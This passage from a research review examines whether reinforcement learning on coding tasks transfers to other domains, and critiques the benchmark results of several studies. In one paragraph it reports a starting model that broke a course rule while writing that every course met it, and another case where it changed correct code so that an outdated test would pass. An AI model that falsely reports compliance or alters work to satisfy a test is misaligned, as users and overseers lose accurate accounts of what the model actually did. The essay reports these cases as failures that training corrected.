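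A more serious limitation is that the cases all come from tasks the starting model failed and the trained model solved. Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so if we ran an unchanged model twice and read only the tasks it failed the first time and solved the second, we would also find forgotten requirements in the first attempts and careful work in the second. The starting model's two DeepSWE scores differ by about five tasks with no training in between. The cases show what better work looks like, but to establish that training made it more common, we would need counts over all attempts, including those where the trained model did worse.

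### Counts from other research groups

Independent evidence also matters because Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI laboratories and so has an interest in showing that its tasks teach general skills. Through *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, the company offers repository, terminal and office tasks, advertises published gains on public benchmarks, and lets some laboratories pay only if the data improve the results they care about.

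The closest independent test is *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Xiaomi and several universities. The researchers built 5,545 tasks by removing working features from existing software, then trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 to write them again, using a plain pass/fail reward. The model's score rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the finding that coding RL helps on new software benchmarks doesn't depend on Surge AI's data.

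Ye and colleagues also counted the agent's actions. On three benchmarks outside the training set, it read and searched about 40% to 55% more before its first edit. Its checks on its own work increased less consistently. The average number of different checks after the last edit rose from 2.01 to 2.61 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 0.80 to 0.96 on SWE-Bench Pro, but hardly changed on ProgramBench, where the task is to write whole programs. The reward gave no partial credit for checking, so an agent can evidently learn to check more without such credit.

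Ye and colleagues compared attempts at the same task by the same version of the model and found that success was most closely linked to the agent writing and running its own checks. Attempts with such checks succeeded 4.2 points more often (interval 1.8 to 6.6). Attempts with more reading beforehand, the habit that grew most, succeeded only 0.7 points more often, which could easily be chance. The link between checking and success may not be causal, because an agent whose work is going well may be more likely to reach the stage of testing it.

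*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a project from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, found a similar pattern in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much smaller model. During training on repository tasks, the share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and the number of files it examined before its first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9. Recovery from mistakes improved much less. Among attempts in which a command failed, the share that eventually succeeded rose from 63.9% to 66.8%. Some of the extra rereading may be due to longer attempts, which offer more occasions to reread.

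The studies seem to disagree about whether attempts get shorter or longer. Mehta and colleagues present shorter attempts as part of the improvement, but Du and colleagues found that attempts got much longer, and Ye and colleagues found both. Sorting the results by how long the attempts were at the start suggests a simple pattern.

| Study and task set | Length before | Length after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
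| Ye and colleagues, ProgramBench | 155 | 123 | −21% |
| Mehta and colleagues, DeepSWE | 150 | 98 | −35% |
| Mehta and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 3 | 102 | 78 | −24% |
| Ye and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 59 | 70 | +17% |
| Du and colleagues, training tasks | 47 | 83 | +78% |
| Ye and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | 37 | 50 | +34% |

The attempts that were longest before training got shorter, and the shortest got longer. The comparison is rough because the figures mix medians with means and cover three different models. Still, training may have taught agents that stop early to keep going and agents that take unnecessary steps to be more direct. If so, a drop in steps depends on how long a model's attempts were before training, and is not a habit that coding RL generally teaches.

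Models can also learn to check their work too much. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model in training at Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. The model scored 11% higher than its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro, but it had begun to overthink and to verify its work excessively. This habit earns reward when tests are hidden and the model has plenty of time, but it may annoy someone who wants a quick edit.

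Gains also do not always carry over from one harness to another. Du and colleagues compared KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another developer had trained with SFT and RL, with its starting model. The trained model scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code and 4.2 points higher in OpenCode, but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. With 500 tasks and one run in each harness, those differences could be noise. Still, they are a reason for caution about Mehta and colleagues' results in two unfamiliar harnesses, since a general way of working should help in any harness.

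### Training on office work instead

None of these groups tested their trained agents on work unrelated to software. Surge AI's researchers instead trained a model on office work and tested it on code. Two papers from August 2026 describe the same run. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the agent's behaviour, and *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the training.

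The starting model was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The 363 training tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web research and similar work, and successful attempts usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. The training included no software tasks, but it raised the model's score on repository work (SWE-Bench Pro) from 20.5% to 26.3% and on Terminal-Bench 2 from 44.9% to 47.7%. The model also improved by 3.5 to 9.6 points on three benchmarks of general tool use.

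The agent's behaviour also changed on SWE-Bench Pro, measured across all 731 tasks. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112, and the agent spent less of its reading on material it had already seen. Because the training data contained no repositories, these changes are the best evidence in the three Surge AI papers that working habits transfer from one kind of work to another.

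Ritchie and colleagues also found the same mistake in both settings. Asked to plan a student's timetable using only second-year courses, the starting model correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it added that course and wrote that every course met the rule. In a software task, the model had to make a program preserve certain line breaks, and at first its code did. It then found an old test that required one of those breaks to be removed, and changed the correct code to pass the test. In both tasks, the model broke a requirement it had earlier followed in order to fix a local problem. The trained model kept to the requirement each time.

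Like the coding cases, these come only from tasks that the trained model newly solved. On SWE-Bench Pro, it newly solved 77 tasks, but the net gain was only about 42, so it must have failed about 35 tasks that the starting model had solved. The case studies leave out those failures.

Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole effect either. The starting model rarely completed an office task, so the researchers first used SFT on 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another Moonshot AI model. They did not measure the effects of SFT and RL separately. The model could have picked up its habit of testing by imitating Kimi, which was probably trained on many coding tasks. In that case, some of the apparent transfer from office work to code would come from Kimi's coding training.

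The reward was mainly the share of a task's criteria that the agent met, but attempts that met less than half of them could still earn up to 0.40 for calling tools, using a variety of them and finishing normally. This encouraged the model to try things and hand in a result, which could raise scores on many benchmarks without making the work more careful. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this in the August paper but did not train a model without this part of the reward. The incentive can't directly explain the increase in formal tests, since they were not part of the reward.

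The two kinds of work also overlap more than the word "office" suggests. According to the August paper, the training tasks included work in terminals, which software agents use to explore repositories and run tests. Practice with shell commands could account for some of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro, although the improvement on Terminal-Bench 2 was smaller.

### From code back to office work

Even if office training strengthened general working habits, the office experiment doesn't show that coding RL would improve office work. If repairing a repository takes both knowledge of software and habits that are useful in any long task, then an improvement on repositories after office training suggests stronger habits, because office training teaches little about software. For coding RL to improve office work, it would have to strengthen the same habits in a form that the agent can use there.

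Software work could fail to teach general habits in at least two ways. An agent can usually check software quickly by running the program or its tests. An agent trained on code might therefore learn to run tests whenever it can, without learning how to check a timetable or a library catalogue, where it has to invent the check. A model that has already practised coding a lot may also have little to gain from more, which may be why the small reasoning models no longer improved at mathematics. Transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other, as it was between mathematics and code in the *Falcon-H1R* experiments.

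The direct test would be to train one copy of a model on software and another on office work, with the same budget and no supervised fine-tuning, and then test both copies on both kinds of task. None of the Surge AI papers makes this comparison. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* comes closer by tracking a code agent's scores on other agent tasks, but it has no matching run trained on other data.

Experiments on agents outside software give mixed evidence on whether training transfers to new environments. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in shopping, search and game environments, and found large gains in the training environment but small, uneven gains elsewhere. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) links better transfer to environments that give the agent a lot of information and require long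 plans, and finds that realism matters less. Repository work has both features, so training on it may transfer better than training in most of the environments Xi and colleagues studied.

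## The view that gains reach only tasks resembling code

Xi and colleagues' agents improved greatly in the environments they trained in but only a little elsewhere. The narrow-transfer view holds that most reinforcement learning works this way, because training makes certain patterns of reasoning more common, such as planning an algorithm, working through it and testing the result, and other tasks benefit only if they need the same patterns. On this view, practice with code might help a model write a proof but not interpret a contract, since that involves no algorithm to plan or output to test.

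Hu and colleagues draw the boundary between structured and unstructured reasoning. Structured reasoning follows definite logical steps in exact notation, as in mathematics and code. Unstructured reasoning has no fixed sequence of steps and depends on background knowledge, judgement and the ability to handle ambiguity, as in law, medicine and finance.

To check that mathematics and code really share patterns, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning as planning, setting up, executing, checking and so on. They then compared how often each label appeared in different domains, using the Jeffreys divergence:

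J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of steps with label i in the two domains. J is 0 when the shares are identical. If one domain had 60% execution and 40% planning and the other had the reverse, J would be 0.16. The measured values were 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge subjects, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge subjects.

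That ranking fits the theory, but the measure can't support much of it. J is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why mathematics would help code more than code helps mathematics, as Hu and colleagues found. They also argue that knowledge tasks are too varied to help one another, yet pairs of knowledge benchmarks differ by only 0.19 on average, about as much as mathematics differs from code. Label counts also leave out the order of the steps. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues use a finer method to study transfer from puzzles to mathematics. They divide a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning into nine kinds of step and track recurring combinations of them during training. The same analysis of a model trained on code would test the theory more directly.

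### Eighteen released models

Hu and colleagues' larger comparison covers 18 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Of its 16 benchmarks, four test mathematics, seven test code, and five test law, medicine, finance or checking statements against tables. After RL, the models scored an average of 2.87 points higher in the domains they trained on and 3.19 points lower in the others. The median changes were +1.7 and −2.5 points, and 12 of the 18 models scored lower outside their training domains.

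These averages are weak evidence about coding RL, because only five of the models trained on code alone. The rest trained on mathematics, finance, chat, instruction following, or a mixture of mathematics and code. The five code-only models gained roughly 10 points in code and 0.4 points elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of problems and attempts. Their published scores imply that, for a code-trained model, the law and finance tests (LegalBench and FinBench) make up more than four fifths of the out-of-domain weight, and mathematics about 2%. DeepCoder-14B-Preview's 5.68-point out-of-domain loss therefore comes almost entirely from FinBench, where its score fell from 72.0% to 50.0%. Its scores in law and medicine rose slightly.

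Some of the losses are too large to be explained by lost knowledge. Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, trained on code and mathematics, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, which tests whether a model can tell if a table supports a statement. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so the model must usually have failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read. A user would notice this fault, but it doesn't show that the model became worse at reading tables. This model accounts for nearly half of the average 3.19-point loss.

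Hu and colleagues argue that the gains are narrow because of RL itself, not because of overfitting to a large dataset. Their evidence is the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model, which trained on almost no outside data and still lost 23.31 points out-of-domain. But the model lost 44 points on LegalBench while gaining 53 on TabFact and 16 on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, and such mixed results don't look like a general decline in unstructured reasoning.

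Huan and colleagues also found, in a comparison of more than 20 open reasoning models, that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry the improvement to other domains. In controlled runs on mathematics data, though, RL transferred better than SFT. They attribute this to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own attempts. If a developer used both methods, someone comparing the model before and after training could blame RL for narrowness that SFT caused.

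### The 15-point gain in mathematics

Hu and colleagues report that the five code-only models gained an average of 15.44 points in mathematics, more than they gained in code, and take this as evidence that structured reasoning transfers. The results for individual models are much less consistent. GSM8K, in the last column, consists of primary-school word problems.

| Model trained on code | Kind of starting model | Code gain | Mathematics gain | GSM8K, before and after |
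|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Distilled | +4.6 | +7.8 | 74.7 → 84.8 |
| DeepCoder-14B-Preview | Distilled | −1.9 | −1.3 | 95.1 → 94.7 |
| Absolute Zero 3B | Base | −6.3 | −0.8 | 43.4 → 42.4 |
| Absolute Zero 7B | Base | +30.1 | +39.2 | 11.4 → 80.1 |
| Absolute Zero 14B | Base | +25.0 | about +32 | 24.5 → about 83 |

(The paper prints 8.3% as the last GSM8K score, which would make the average mathematics gain 8.7 points. A score of about 83% reproduces the reported 15.44, so 8.3% is almost certainly a misprint.)

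The two larger Absolute Zero models account for over 90% of the total gain. The other three models gained an average of 1.9 points. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.4% on GSM8K but 49.6% on MATH-500, which is much harder. It also scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, although it was built for code. Hu and colleagues tried two prompts on each base model and kept the better score, but evidently that wasn't enough to get readable answers. Most of the gain in both columns must come from the models learning to give readable answers.

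The evaluation setup can determine whether a model shows a gain or a loss. Zhao and colleagues reported that their 3-billion-parameter model gained 3.7 points in code and 7.7 in mathematics. Hu and colleagues tested the same model and found losses in both.

DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview is a better test of transfer because its starting model already gave readable answers. It gained more in mathematics than in code. It also gained 3.1 points in law, 6.0 in finance and 4.6 on TabFact, while one medical score rose and the other fell. These results are hard to explain if gains reach only tasks resembling code. One small model is weak evidence, but it shows that coding RL can be followed by gains on unstructured tasks.

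### Three copies of one model

In their controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained copies of the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model using DeepCoder's GRPO settings. Each copy made one pass through its 40,000 problems in 625 steps, with a context of 8,192 tokens. The table gives the change in points on 14 of the 16 benchmarks. On the other two, no copy's score changed by more than 1.3 points.

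| Benchmark | Subject | Start (%) | Mathematics copy | Code copy | Knowledge copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 74.7 | +4.2 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 84.2 | +2.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 27.9 | +4.0 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| AMC 2023 | Mathematics | 68.3 | +0.5 | −1.7 | +0.5 |
| HumanEval | Code | 65.2 | +3.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Code | 47.4 | +4.0 | +6.6 | +1.9 |
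| BigCodeBench | Code | 11.2 | −0.3 | +14.1 | −1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Code | 17.5 | +2.8 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| USACO | Code | 5.2 | +0.3 | −5.2 | −1.6 |
| LegalBench | Law | 58.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| PubMedQA | Medicine | 61.6 | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| MedQA | Medicine | 26.1 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| FinBench | Finance | 52.0 | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |
| TabFact | Tables | 66.8 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

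In the controlled run, the copy trained on code lost about 2 points in mathematics under Hu and colleagues' weighting, nearly all of it on GSM8K. Released models trained on code gained 15 points in the same paper. The unreadable answers of the Absolute Zero starting models explain most of this difference, but not why DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview gained 7.8 points from the same starting model as the controlled run. Those two runs used different collections of problems, and they may also have differed in training length or in the limit on response length.

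Hu and colleagues report a statistically significant drop on the knowledge benchmarks after coding RL, but results varied by subject. Law barely changed, one medical score rose while the other fell, and finance fell 4.8 points. All three trained copies of the model lost points in finance, and the copy trained on knowledge tasks lost the most. If practice with structured tasks had damaged unstructured reasoning, that copy should not have lost points. Something the three training runs had in common is a more likely cause.

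Hu and colleagues respond that unstructured tasks have too little in common to help one another. The knowledge copy learned its training tasks, since its average reward rose by 71%, but it still did worse on most of the knowledge benchmarks. This supports the idea that gains stay close to the training tasks, but weakens the idea that a task's structure determines whether it benefits.

The code copy's results on coding benchmarks are also hard to interpret. HumanEval and MBPP both ask for short Python functions, yet the copy's score fell 12.2 points on one and rose 6.6 on the other. On USACO, a set of computing olympiad problems, it went from solving 5.2% to none. A run whose gains didn't carry over to other coding benchmarks may not be a fair test of whether coding ability transfers to mathematics.

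Chance differences between runs could also be large. Hu and colleagues trained a second copy on mathematics for longer and scored it during training. After one pass through the data, it got 72.6% on MATH-500, compared with 87.1% for the mathematics copy in the table. Sampling error on 500 problems can't produce a gap of 14.5 points, so the training or the scoring must have differed. Given this variation, changes of 2 or 3 points are a poor basis for a theory.

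The results for the copy trained on mathematics are more convincing, because it improved on all four mathematics benchmarks and most of the coding ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is more fundamental and coding depends on it. The *Falcon-H1R* ablations showed the same one-way transfer from mathematics to coding in a stronger model.

### Training on six domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation problems, the model must predict what a Python program will return, or which input would produce a given output, without running the program.

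The transfer experiment used 3,000 problems from each of six domains. A separate copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model was trained on each domain's problems, and another copy was trained on all 18,000. The experiment was then repeated with the 32-billion-parameter base model.

Mathematics, code and science scores improved after training on other domains. Logic, simulation and table scores improved substantially only after training on the same domain. Training on other domains readily raised scores on the easier tests in mathematics (MATH-500 and AMC) and code (HumanEval and MBPP), but helped much less on the harder AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. It made almost no difference on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, or CodeI/O, the simulation test. The copy trained on a mixture of all the domains did about as well as the copies trained on a single domain did on their own subjects, and sometimes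 better, though it had six times as much data.

The simulation result fits poorly with the view that gains spread to similar tasks. Few tasks resemble programming more than tracing a program does, but training on writing code hardly improved performance on CodeI/O, which tests tracing. Similarity may not be enough when the model starts from a very low score.

Cheng and colleagues offer a different explanation, the pretraining-exposure hypothesis. It holds that transfer depends mainly on how well pretraining covered the new task, and less on how closely that task resembles the RL training problems. Pretraining data contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so RL on almost any reasoning task can bring out a model's ability in those subjects. The data contains far fewer logic grids and program traces, so models must learn to solve grids and trace programs from direct practice.

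The two theories make different predictions about law and medicine. Both subjects are common in books and on the web, so the exposure hypothesis seems to predict that coding RL would help with them. If structure is what matters, coding RL shouldn't help. Cheng and colleagues didn't test either subject, and they didn't measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained. They proposed the exposure hypothesis to explain results they already had.

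Answer formats may account for part of the pattern. In GURU, the model puts its answers in a box for mathematics, science and tables, inside special tags for logic, and in a structured data format called JSON for simulation. Training on one boxed domain gives practice with the format that could help with the other two, but not with logic or simulation, which each use a different format. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit such effects by training until scores levelled off and by including the 32-billion-parameter model, which follows instructions better. Format also can't explain the whole pattern, because table answers are boxed like mathematics answers, yet tables still gained little at the smaller model size.

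A comparison with other groups' models has the same problem. On Zebra Puzzle, a logic-grid test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full GURU collection scored 39.4%. Three models of the same size that other groups had trained on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. The test gives partial credit, so even a guessed grid should earn something. Scores near zero suggest that these models rarely produced a grid the scoring program could read.

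The difficulty of the training problems affected transfer as well. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on unfiltered mathematics problems and another on mainly hard ones, for 200 steps each. The copy trained on hard problems scored higher in mathematics, by 5.9 points on AIME 2024 and 6.3 on AMC. But it scored 9.2 points lower on the coding benchmark HumanEval (73.1% compared with 82.3%), where its accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps. Both copies scored about 11% on LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark. Developers who filter coding problems for difficulty may face a similar trade-off, although this experiment used only mathematics problems for training.

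Cheng and colleagues probably overstate transfer because of how they chose their checkpoints, the saved versions of a model during training. They tested each run on 13 tasks every 10 steps and reported the checkpoint with the highest average on those same tasks. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If each average had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 independent checks would be about 1.9 points too high even if the model never changed.

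Choosing checkpoints this way also favours those with broad ability. Most of the 13 tasks lie outside any single training domain, so a checkpoint that had begun to lose other skills would be less likely to be chosen. The real gains in mathematics and science from coding RL may therefore be smaller than reported, and some harm may have gone unreported. The lack of transfer to logic and simulation is more believable, because the selection rule should have favoured checkpoints that showed such transfer.

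### Mathematics as a source and as a target

Two of Hu's co-authors returned to the question in July 2026 with a newer model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) mainly wanted to guarantee a minimum accuracy on unseen problems. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B for 200 steps each on mathematics, code, general knowledge or SQL, the language of database queries. Each trained copy taught a "student", a version of the original model with only 3,984 adjustable numbers. Adjusting so few numbers makes a stronger guarantee possible because it leaves little room to memorize the training problems.

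An appendix tests each student on the other three domains. For each of the 12 pairs it gives a lower bound, a score that the student's true accuracy exceeds with 95% confidence. The bound is the measured accuracy minus a margin:

margin = (1 + √(1 ÷ n)) × √(ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2m)

With m = 4,096 problems and n = 64 attempts at each, the margin is 1.125 × 0.0212 = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

Nine of the 12 bounds were above the original model's accuracy. Training on mathematics transferred best, with gains in all three other domains, including 25.9 points in general knowledge. Mathematics was also the hardest domain to improve by training on other subjects. The worst result came from training on SQL and testing on mathematics, where the bound was 4.0 points below the original model's accuracy. The margin accounts for 2.4 of those points, so the measured loss was probably about 1.6. Zhu and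 colleagues conclude that practicing mathematics produces widely useful reasoning, while other subjects don't teach the exactness that mathematics needs.

Their results for general knowledge contradict the earlier paper. Scores on the test set, which includes law and medicine, rose after training on any of the other domains, including code. This suggests that structured practice can help with unstructured questions. But the scoring program accepted only boxed answers that matched exactly, and mathematics training rewards boxed answers, so some of the 25.9-point gain from mathematics could come from learning to format answers. Formatting is less likely to explain the smaller gain from code, where training rewarded programs that passed tests.

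Accuracy on SQL stayed low after training on any other domain, with every bound below 13%. Writing database queries is programming, so the benefits of coding RL may be limited even within software. But the SQL task also required the model to query a database over several turns and put its final answer in special tags, so the unfamiliar procedure may explain part of the low accuracy.

### Larger models and longer training

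Supporters of broad transfer can again reply that the models were small, and also that the training was short. Hu and colleagues' controlled copies were trained on each problem once, and Zhu and colleagues trained for 200 steps, compared with 1,600 in Wei and colleagues' repair run. General habits may take longer to learn than tricks for one kind of problem.

Hu and colleagues tested this by following a mathematics run over two passes through its data. After 100 steps, in-domain scores had changed by +1.7 points and out-of-domain scores by −0.3. The changes were +4.5 and −0.9 after 600 steps, and +4.7 and −1.5 after 1,200. More training widened the gap, which counts against the optimists. But the second half of the run reused the same 40,000 problems, so a long run on fresh problems could turn out differently. The model was also small, and the run contained no code.

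They found a similar gap of about 5 points with another algorithm and with another starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They read this as a sign that limited transfer comes from RL itself. However, the Llama model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, so it also improved out-of-domain. The gap shows that training helps most with the tasks practised, which almost everyone accepts. It does not show whether other abilities improve, stay the same or decline, and the two starting models had opposite results on that question.

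Their evidence on model size has the same problem. They compared smaller and larger models in four families and found that the larger models' change in score was 9.6 points better in-domain and 8.0 points better out-of-domain. They stress that the first figure is bigger, but an 8-point improvement outside the training domain is poor evidence that size doesn't help. Half of the comparisons involve Absolute Zero, whose starting scores are unreliable. In the other families, the out-of-domain change got worse with size for DeepCoder (by 9.7 points) and OREAL (by 8.5 points). It got better for a pair of finance models, but the larger of the two came from a different starting family. These comparisons don't settle whether size helps.

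Cheng and colleagues have better evidence, because they trained both model sizes on the same problems with the same recipe. The 32-billion-parameter model, more than four times as large as the other, showed nearly the same pattern. Unlike the smaller model, it made modest gains on table problems, but logic and simulation still needed their own training data. Training on thousands more code problems might extend the gains to those tasks, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might strengthen their results.

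The type of task may matter more than the amount of training. All three controlled studies used coding problems short enough to solve in one response, except for the SQL tasks, which allowed up to five turns. None of the models had to navigate a repository or track requirements over a hundred steps. These experiments give good reason to doubt that training on short programming problems improves reasoning in every subject, but they hardly test Mehta and colleagues' claim about the habits models learn from long software tasks.

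## The view that reinforcement learning brings out ability already present

According to the elicitation view, when a model scores higher in mathematics after training on code, the gain is real but owes little to the code. Pretraining exposes a model to an enormous amount of mathematics, which it then uses unreliably. It may abandon a sound method, repeat itself until it hits the length limit, or put a correct answer where the scoring program can't find it. These failures lower the reward in nearly every subject, so nearly any reinforcement learning should reduce them.

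One way to test this view is to change the training data. If RL on chat or games raises mathematics scores as much as RL on code does, the gain doesn't depend on code. That wouldn't prove the model already had the ability, since chat and games might both teach something new. Researchers have therefore also trained models with meaningless rewards to see whether scores still rise, and given the starting model many attempts to see whether it could already solve the problems it seemed to learn to solve through training.

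### Chat prompts instead of mathematics

*Where and What to Reward?* found the HumanEval gains of 24 to 26 points in copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each trained on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. An automatic check scored the mathematics and web answers. A reward model scored the chat answers without comparing them to a correct answer.

| Training prompts | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 |
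|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Web questions, mostly science | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

(AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to one from GPT-4 Turbo, after adjusting for length.)

The chat-trained copy scored only 0.6 points below the mathematics-trained copy on MATH500, although just 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. That gap is too small to be meaningful, since two runs of a single recipe differed by 2 points on this test. The coding gains are also hard to attribute to the subject of the training, because the mathematics and web prompts contained almost no programming. The chat-trained copy is weaker evidence for this, since 24% of its prompts concerned technology and computing.

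The experiment included no copy of the model trained on code, so it doesn't show how coding RL would compare. A coding run on this model would have to raise its MATH500 score by clearly more than 8 points to show that the code itself helped.

In the same paper, another model labelled every wrong MATH500 answer as either a format error, meaning sound reasoning with a badly presented answer, or a reasoning error. After chat training, format errors fell from 1.8% to 0.8% of all answers, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. So fewer reasoning errors account for 6.6 points of the 7.6-point improvement, and elicitation must involve more than better-presented answers. But the reasoning errors include responses that repeat a phrase over and over or merely restate the problem, and a model can stop doing that without getting better at mathematics.

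Formatting matters far more on the coding tests. A copy trained for one pass through the mathematics prompts scored 7.3% on HumanEval, down from 58.5%. After five passes the score was 81.1%. The paper attributes the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. A model doesn't lose the ability to program and then regain it from mathematics problems. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base often printed line breaks in its code as literal symbols, and repairing them raised its MBPP score from 9.8% to 43.1%. Like the strict mathematics scores in Wei and colleagues' experiment, these starting scores understate what the model could do.

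### Games instead of code

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers a comparison closer to programming. The researchers built more than 100 generators of puzzles and problems that a program can check. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on one category, and tested them on others. The "algorithmic" category is the closest to programming, because its tasks require the model to carry out searches and other procedures, though not to write code. The table gives changes in points, with dashes for combinations they did not report.

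| Tested on | Start (%) | Algorithmic training | Algebra training | Logic training | Games training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | +29.1 | – | – | +21.8 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | +15.6 | +16.6 | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | +22.3 | – | – | +6.0 |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |
| Algorithmic | 13.5 | – | +7.2 | +2.9 | – |
| Games | 8.4 | – | +0.8 | −0.8 | – |
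| ARC puzzles | 6.5 | – | −2.3 | – | −2.2 |

Stojanovski and colleagues interpret the large gains in algebra and geometry as a sign that practicing procedures teaches skills useful across mathematics. But training on games produced three quarters as much gain in algebra. Performance on arithmetic tasks improved about equally after training on algebra or algorithms, and performance on cognition tasks improved about equally after training on logic or games, so much of the benefit seems to come from practice of any kind.

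Geometry is the exception, where algorithmic training raised the score 16 points more than training on games did. The starting score of 0.8% is suspiciously low for a model that scored 48.5% on MATH, and Stojanovski and colleagues rewarded good formatting as well as correct answers, so some of the gain may come from better formatting. But formatting alone doesn't explain why algorithmic training helped so much more than games. This result therefore favors the view that the type of training matters.

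Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, did include a coding run. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same optimization recipe, one on 100 games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. In the games, the model saw a grid of text symbols and chose one move at a time. On the programming problems, it received a reward only if its code passed every test. All three copies then attempted each of 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems three times.

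| Training | Accuracy (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.04 | – |
| Code | 58.98 | +2.94 |
| Mathematics | 62.29 | +6.25 |
| Games | 63.48 | +7.44 |

Code helped least. The copy trained on games beat the copy trained on code by 4.5 points, with an interval of 3.6 to 5.4. This counts against the view that code is especially good for teaching reasoning, and also against a simple version of elicitation in which all practice should work equally well. However, the copy trained on code improved at its own tasks more slowly and less steadily than the copy trained on mathematics, so its training may just have been less effective. There was only one run per domain, and the interval doesn't cover differences between runs.

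The ranking also depends on the test conditions. The copy trained on mathematics led at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens per answer. At the 32,000-token limit used in the table, it solved slightly more problems than the copy trained on games when each had three attempts per problem (74.7% against 74.2%), but the difference is within the noise.

The clearest change was in the share of answers cut off by the token limit, which fell from 22.6% to 6.5% after games training. If none of the cut-off answers counted as correct, accuracy among completed answers fell from about 72% to 68%. The whole gain could therefore come from finishing more often, with the newly finished problems probably harder than the rest. Doubling the limit from 16,000 tokens raised the untrained model's score by less than 2 points, so the model apparently needed to learn when to stop. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found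 that mathematics and code training also reduced cut-off answers.

### Random and incorrect rewards

The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from an older paper, *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and replaced the usual correctness check with progressively worse reward signals. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

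| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come largely from the model. Shao and colleagues identified one possible source, a habit they call code reasoning, in which the model works through a mathematics problem by writing Python without being able to run it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% before training to about 90% or more after training with spurious rewards. Answers containing code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

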